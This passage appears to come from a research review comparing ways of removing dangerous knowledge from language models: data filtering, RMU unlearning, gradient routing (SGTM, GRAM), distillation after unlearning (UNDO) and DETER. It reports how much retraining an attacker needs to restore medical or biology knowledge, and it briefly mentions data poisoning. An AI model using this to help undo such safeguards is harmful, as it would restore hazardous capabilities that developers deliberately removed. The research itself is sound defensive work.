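Two studies of medical knowledge appear to conflict on whether filtering or unlearning with RMU is more robust to further training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford describe filtering as about ten times as robust as unlearning. In *DETER*, the model with RMU took 1.34 to 1.47 times as much retraining as the model with filtering alone, so unlearning seems slightly more robust there.

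Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model, which had learned medicine and still had most of that knowledge after RMU. *DETER* reports on RMU applied to a model trained on filtered documents, so there was much less knowledge to suppress, and RMU added a little protection beyond what the filter provided. Both results fit the view that RMU mostly suppresses knowledge.

The figure of ten also applies only to the strongest form of filtering. The table compares the results of both studies, using the largest models in each, with the number of retraining tokens needed after document filtering set to 1.

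| Treatment | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | *DETER*, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an unfiltered model | 0.7 | – |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| RMU on a document-filtered model | – | 1.5 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 2 | – |
| Token filtering with removal | 9 | 2.2 |

Undoing document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU. Token removal was nine times as durable as document filtering in one study and about twice as durable in the other. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different model sizes and filter settings, and in *DETER* the advantage of token removal grew with model size.

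The 1.5 figure is harder to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that document filtering beat post-training methods by more than a factor of ten. They used circuit breaking instead of RMU, but how they measured recovery probably matters more. They asked questions about precise facts, whereas both medical studies measured loss on medical articles and stopped counting when that loss matched the unfiltered model's.

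Loss on general text is easier to recover than precise facts. Suppose a share $q$ of the tokens in medical articles state specific facts and the rest are ordinary medical prose. The average loss is

$$L=(1-q)\,L_{\text{prose}}+q\,L_{\text{facts}}.$$

If $q$, the share of the text that consists of facts, is 5 percent, a model whose loss on the prose is 0.1 lower than another model's can have a loss on the facts that is 1.9 higher and still have the same average loss. A few articles are enough to teach a model how medical papers sound. But a specific fact may appear in only one or two documents, and the retraining data may not include them.

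In *DETER*, the filtered model trained on medical papers before the comparison, while the unfiltered model had seen mostly web text and didn't get this extra training. Some of the filtered model's recovery may therefore have come from practice with the format. This could help explain why the document-filtered model with a billion parameters matched the unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models hadn't caught up on biology questions after about 3,000 times as much text, though they were larger and the subject was different.

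*DETER* provides some direct evidence that the two measures diverge. Its largest models continued training well after matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical text, but they still differed in how well they predicted the answers to medical questions. In the protein study, however, recovering the general loss took more training than recovering the predictions about mutations. Those predictions depend on patterns across many proteins, so making them may be more like writing fluent prose than recalling an isolated fact.

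Even a fair comparison of two models can depend on how they are retrained. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found in a short test on the *Deep Ignorance* models that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, but it limits this conclusion to its own runs and budget.

### A test that would settle it

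Researchers need to compare filtering and unlearning on otherwise identical models. *TamperBench* provides shared tools for retraining, but it covers existing models whose developers used different data. The *Deep Ignorance* models would be a better starting point because they share an architecture and most of their training text. Researchers could apply both RMU and the best combination from Xiao and colleagues to the unfiltered model without paying for another pretraining run.

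Every model should then get the same retraining, including the unmodified one. For a given cost $c$, the share of the lost knowledge that has come back is

$$R(c)=\frac{S_{\text{method}}(c)-S_{\text{guess}}}{S_{\text{unfiltered}}(c)-S_{\text{guess}}},$$

where each $S(c)$ is a score after retraining at that cost and $S_{\text{guess}}$ is the score from guessing. This removes the credit for lucky guesses and for practice with the format. Publishing the whole curve would be better than a single figure, since a method may hold out for a while and then fail suddenly.

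The researchers should calculate $R(c)$ separately for facts in the retraining data and for independent facts that are not in it. Results for the independent facts would show whether the knowledge was still in the weights, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Almost by definition, a filtered model should not recover these facts, so any recovery would suggest that the filter missed something. Results for the facts in the retraining data would show how quickly someone can teach the model the subject again, which matters more to an attacker who has a good collection of text. Loss on unseen text would be a useful third measure, mainly for comparison with older studies.

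People who did not help develop the methods should choose how to retrain the models, with the same budget for each, and report the best result they find. They should repeat the test at several model sizes, because the effect of size differs between existing studies. Among Rathi and Radford's language models, larger ones needed less retraining relative to their pretraining. Among the protein models, larger ones needed more relative to their pretraining, because they started further behind, although they learned faster.

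The cost $c$ should include labour as well as computing. To measure the labour, the researchers could choose a harmless subject, such as cheesemaking, and time how long people with different levels of skill take to assemble the training text without a ready-made collection. For a language model, assembling the text may well cost more than everything else in the test.

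## Methods that combine filtering and unlearning

The simplest way to combine filtering and unlearning is to apply one after the other, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they added circuit breaking to their filtered models. Three other approaches combine them more closely. Gradient routing confines what a model learns from dangerous text to a few parameters, which the developer later deletes. A second approach applies unlearning and then trains a new model to imitate the result. The third, DETER, filters the corpus and uses some of the removed text to push the model away from the subject during pretraining. These three approaches make removal more durable or more tolerant of label errors, but none has been shown in tests to stop a model from inferring the removed knowledge from remaining clues.

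### Confining knowledge to parameters that a developer can delete

When a model trains on a passage, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to predict that passage better. Normally it changes all the parameters. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of these changes depending on the text. A developer reserves a small part of the network for the target domain, lets labelled text from that domain change only the reserved part, and deletes this part after training.

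Cloud and colleagues argue that labels for dangerous text are never complete, and that gradient routing can partly make up for the gaps through an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in a subject, the model tends to use it for unlabelled text on that subject too, so much of what it learns from that text is also stored there. This is their answer to the objection that a developer who can label the dangerous text might as well filter it out.

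In one experiment with gradient routing, researchers trained a model of 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from predicting "California" to one position in its activations. After training, the same position also corresponded to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not done this for those words. In another experiment, they tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a model of 28 million parameters. When only some of the stories had labels, gradient routing did better than every other method they tested, including filtering out the labelled stories.

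In *Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). It treats three groups of text differently:

- For text that a classifier confidently labels as part of the target domain, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved ones.
- For text that the classifier confidently labels as harmless, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
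- The remaining text trains the whole model in the normal way.

In its simplest form, a training step on text from the first group is

$$\theta_{\text{reserved}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{reserved}} - \eta\,\nabla \ell, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the text, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient for the reserved parameters, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Cloud and colleagues' version blocked gradients at the activations instead, which disturbed the rest of the training more and let more of the unwanted knowledge escape.

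### The Spanish and biology experiments

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved for Spanish one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 units that process each token separately. They then hid the labels of some Spanish stories to simulate a classifier missing those stories.

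Filtering worked much less well as soon as it missed a few Spanish stories, while SGTM got worse only slowly as more stories went unlabelled. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed the language almost as well as a perfect filter. However, its finished model was worse at English, performing only about as well as the filtered model had 80 percent of the way through training.

To measure how much the model had learned from the unlabelled stories, Shilov and colleagues defined

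$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the corpus}}.$$

When 20 percent of the Spanish had no label, the corpus contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.0067. For a filter, the leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

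Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters, as absorption would predict. But the other parameters changed by similar amounts on Spanish and English text, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in them. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes also matters.

Spanish is an easy target because its vocabulary is distinctive. The second experiment targeted biology in English Wikipedia, using a 254-million-parameter model and labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Each article got only one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

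The table converts the losses into computation. A figure of 95 percent means that ordinary training on the full corpus would do equally well with 95 percent less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high figure is good for biology but bad for other subjects. The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because the filtered models were trained for the same number of steps, and therefore on more text about other subjects.

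SGTM left the model with only as much knowledge of biology as ordinary training would give it with 1 percent of the computation, compared with 5 percent for the weak filter. SGTM also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but far less than the weak filter, which had already removed most of the biology.

Shilov and colleagues argue for SGTM on the grounds that the SGTM model always knew less biology than the other models when compared at points in training where they predicted other text equally well. A developer who only needs to remove most of a subject might still choose the weak filter, which also did better on general knowledge. The case for SGTM is stronger if even a little remaining knowledge is dangerous. Shilov and colleagues found much the same pattern when they removed military history and warfare instead of biology.

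SGTM was about as durable as filtering. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million. On this test, even the weak filter withstood about 6.5 times as much training as RMU. That ratio is between Rathi and Radford's 1.5 for document filtering and O'Brien and colleagues' figure of more than ten.

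The SGTM model might be slow to relearn biology partly because it is a worse model overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, when its general knowledge was no better than the SGTM model's. The two models then took about equally long to relearn biology. The SGTM model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been only superficially removed.

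A developer could also keep a copy with the reserved parameters intact for approved users, which Li and colleagues saw as one of the advantages of unlearning. But in the standard version of SGTM, this copy is poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. A looser version reduced the penalty to 30 percent, but deleting its reserved parameters removed less biology knowledge than filtering did.

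### Whether gradient routing works in larger models

Leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues increased the size of their bilingual models from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this continues, SGTM would tolerate label errors better in larger models. Filtering, however, may need to be more accurate in larger models to give the same protection. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning (planting malicious documents in a corpus), which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

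Sixty-four million parameters is still tiny, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM gives each dangerous subject its own removable module. With the virology module deleted, it closely matched a filtered model at every size. Both fell further behind the unfiltered model on virology as they grew, although the larger models still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones.

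All the text in that series had correct labels, so it doesn't show whether absorption gets stronger with size. Roland and colleagues tested missing labels separately, on models of 800 million parameters. With labels on only half the data, GRAM removed much more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did.

However, they removed those labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss text that differs from its training examples, such as a forum post about a subject it learned from scientific papers. The reserved part of the network might fail to absorb that text for the same reason. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question, along with how to turn a model trained this way into a chat assistant. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is better evidence on the effect of classifier errors because its label errors came from a real classifier.

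Roland and colleagues also tested durability only briefly, fine-tuning models of every size on about half a million tokens. They expect that much more data or computation would bring back some of the knowledge, even in filtered models. Anthropic adds that the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and that some dangerous capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

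Gradient routing mainly addresses the problem that developers can't label a corpus accurately enough. It does less to stop a model from inferring what it wasn't taught. When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM on LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would remain useful once models could work out missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that both would still help, because a model that had to rebuild virology from its prompt might need to process millions of tokens, which the developer of a closed model could monitor. Under this argument, a capable model might still succeed, and the protection comes from making the attempt slow and visible.

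SGTM might absorb some inferred knowledge if the clues are in unlabelled text, because training on that text can change the reserved parameters. It can't absorb knowledge inferred from clues in text labelled as harmless, because those parameters are off when the model trains on that text. None of these experiments separated inferred knowledge from knowledge the model learned directly.

### Unlearning and then training a fresh model

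Gradient routing has to start before pretraining. Lee and colleagues wanted to make unlearning durable in a model that has already been trained, and first asked why unlearning fails even when the model appears to have lost all the targeted knowledge.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

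They also trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the same English-only model. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Two models can therefore behave alike even though one still has the hidden knowledge in its parameters. A new model trained on the other model's outputs starts without that knowledge and learns only from what those outputs contain. Similarly, someone who learns a song only from a singer who always skips the second verse won't learn that verse, even if the singer remembers it.

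Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues apply unlearning first, then use the unlearned model as the teacher. For each token of a large unlabelled corpus, the new model, or student, adjusts its probabilities $p_S$ to match the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ by reducing

$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

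where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

The corpus can include dangerous text, because the student copies the teacher's predictions rather than the text itself. If unlearning has made the teacher's predictions on that text useless, the student learns little about the subject. This method doesn't require finding every dangerous document, but the unlearning has to work on documents that were not used for it.

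Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depended on how well the original unlearning worked. In arithmetic, the best method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 percent to about 1 percent, and on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80 percent. RMU left accuracy at 7 percent on multiplication and division and 62 percent on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

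Filtering the text used for distillation might not have the same effect. A member of the team gave the example of a teacher model that has learned the locations of a company's two data centres, one of which is secret. Even when a sentence mentions only the public location, the teacher will assign some probability to the secret one, and the student can learn it from those probabilities. Unlearning before distillation is meant to prevent such leaks.

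Training a student model on the predictions of an unlearned teacher addresses the objection that unlearning doesn't last, and it needs few labels. It doesn't remove the clues from the corpus, so the student might still infer some of the missing knowledge from the teacher's predictions on harmless text. The student also inherits any damage that unlearning did to the teacher's other abilities.

### The price of a cheaper version

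Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this UNDO. It mixes the unlearned model's parameters with random numbers $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is replaced with random numbers, and $\beta$ scales those numbers. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both to 1 starts again from a random model. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the abilities to keep, or has gone through the corpus once.

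More damage destroys more hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measured robustness as the share of the gap between ordinary unlearning and perfect filtering that UNDO closed:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearning}}}{P_{\text{filtering}}-P_{\text{unlearning}}},$$

where each $P$ is performance on the removed subject after retraining. UNDO closed about half the gap for roughly 30 percent of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. At its strongest settings, it matched filtering for 60 to 80 percent of that computation.

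Fabien Roger, who had questioned how the method differed from filtering, called closing half the gap "brutally expensive". He had hoped for nearly full robustness with about 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining, and suggested damaging only the relevant parts of the network. A member of the team agreed that this was promising but warned against treating the 30 percent figure as fixed. Full distillation had taken about as much computation as pretraining in these experiments, whereas Roger would have expected about a tenth as much. The team suspected that its pretraining runs had been unusually short, or that it had chosen a poor setting for distillation.

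If Roger's expectation is right, UNDO could be much cheaper for a large developer. The added cost is also small for a company that already planned to distil its model. Roger later accepted that a partial run could be a useful trial before an expensive full run.

UNDO worked less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to a real model, Google's open Gemma 2 2B, to remove the biology and computer security knowledge that WMDP tests. It made relearning slower than unlearning alone did, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about five points. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability.

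Lee and colleagues had used a mild setting, with $\alpha$ at 0.25. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, the MMLU score after repair was only 37 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original model, and at 0.6 it was no better than guessing. They attribute the lower scores to too little repair training, because Google had trained Gemma on 2 trillion tokens and they could repair it with only 300 million. This is plausible, since heavier damage took more data to repair in the small models too, but the experiment doesn't show that a company with more computation would avoid the loss.

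### Pushing a model away from the filtered text

In *DETER* (2026), Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi used part of the text that a filter removes to make the model worse at predicting text on the filtered subject, while ordinary pretraining continued on everything else.

Like Rathi and Radford, they tested this on medicine. A classifier ranked the documents in a web corpus by how medical they were, and they removed the highest-ranked documents until these made up 20 percent of the tokens. The most clearly medical quarter of the removed text became the material for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on this material, which in simplified form is

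$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{medical}}.$$

The plus sign makes the loss on medical text rise instead of fall. The multiplier $c$ makes the suppression steps larger than the ordinary ones. It was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest.

Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model's other abilities. In this method, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps may repair the damage. In small models, six other, more elaborate methods of suppressing the subject gave a worse balance between durable suppression and general ability.

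Training programs keep a running record of recent gradients and use it to choose the next step. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for pretraining and suppression. When they used one record for both in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, with no gain in durability.

Suppression adds about 2 percent to training computation. Storing the second record also increases the memory requirement by a third to a half.

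#### What label errors do here

Glarou and Jaggi set two thresholds because different errors harm the filter and the suppression steps. The filter must miss as few medical documents as possible. On test documents, it caught 99 percent of the medical ones, but only 45 percent of the documents it removed were medical. The suppression steps train the model against every document they use, so few of those documents should be non-medical. About 94 percent of the documents above the suppression threshold were medical, but they included only half of all the medical documents.

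The model still learns some medicine from medical documents that the filter misses. Suppression can counteract this only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. The effect did spread to some extent. Suppression on web pages also made the models worse at predicting medical research papers and the answers to medical exam questions. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so they can't say how many documents the filter could miss before the method stopped working. There is better evidence on that question for SGTM.

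#### Results at a billion parameters

The table compares the largest models, which have about a billion parameters. The first four columns of numbers give the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model. For questions, this is the loss on the correct answer. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
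|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Recovering from DETER took about 20 times as much retraining as recovering from document filtering alone. RMU initially raised the loss on medical questions more than DETER did, but recovering from it took less than a tenth as much text as recovering from DETER.

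A rise of $x$ in loss multiplies the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the tokens of a correct answer by $e^{-x}$. For biology, this factor is 0.64 with document filtering alone and 0.55 with DETER, so the filter causes most of the harm and suppression adds a little. For general questions, the factors are 0.97 and 0.85, so most of the harm comes from suppression.

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. Undoing it took 3 times as much retraining at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million and 13.5 times at 521 million. However, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each combination of size and method, and they changed some settings for the largest size. Starting suppression later in pretraining raised the figure for the 521-million-parameter model to 16 times but harmed its biology capability more.

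Two million tokens is a small amount of text, equal to about 20 novels or 0.01 percent of what the largest model trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining to 16 million tokens, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no longer did worse than the token-filtered one.

Someone who retrains a DETER model may also get a less useful model. By the time the 521-million-parameter DETER model had caught up on medical papers, its loss on general questions was 0.71 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.15 higher for the document-filtered model.

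DETER mainly addresses the problem of durability. It may also help with inference, since its suppression steps work against medical predictions whether the model learned the facts directly or pieced them together. But the experiments can't distinguish inferred knowledge from knowledge in documents the filter missed. The results partly support the 2024 footnote on loss of ability, because filtering noticeably harms biology even before suppression is applied. The filter removes a fifth of the corpus, and more than half of the removed text is not medical by the classifier's own test.
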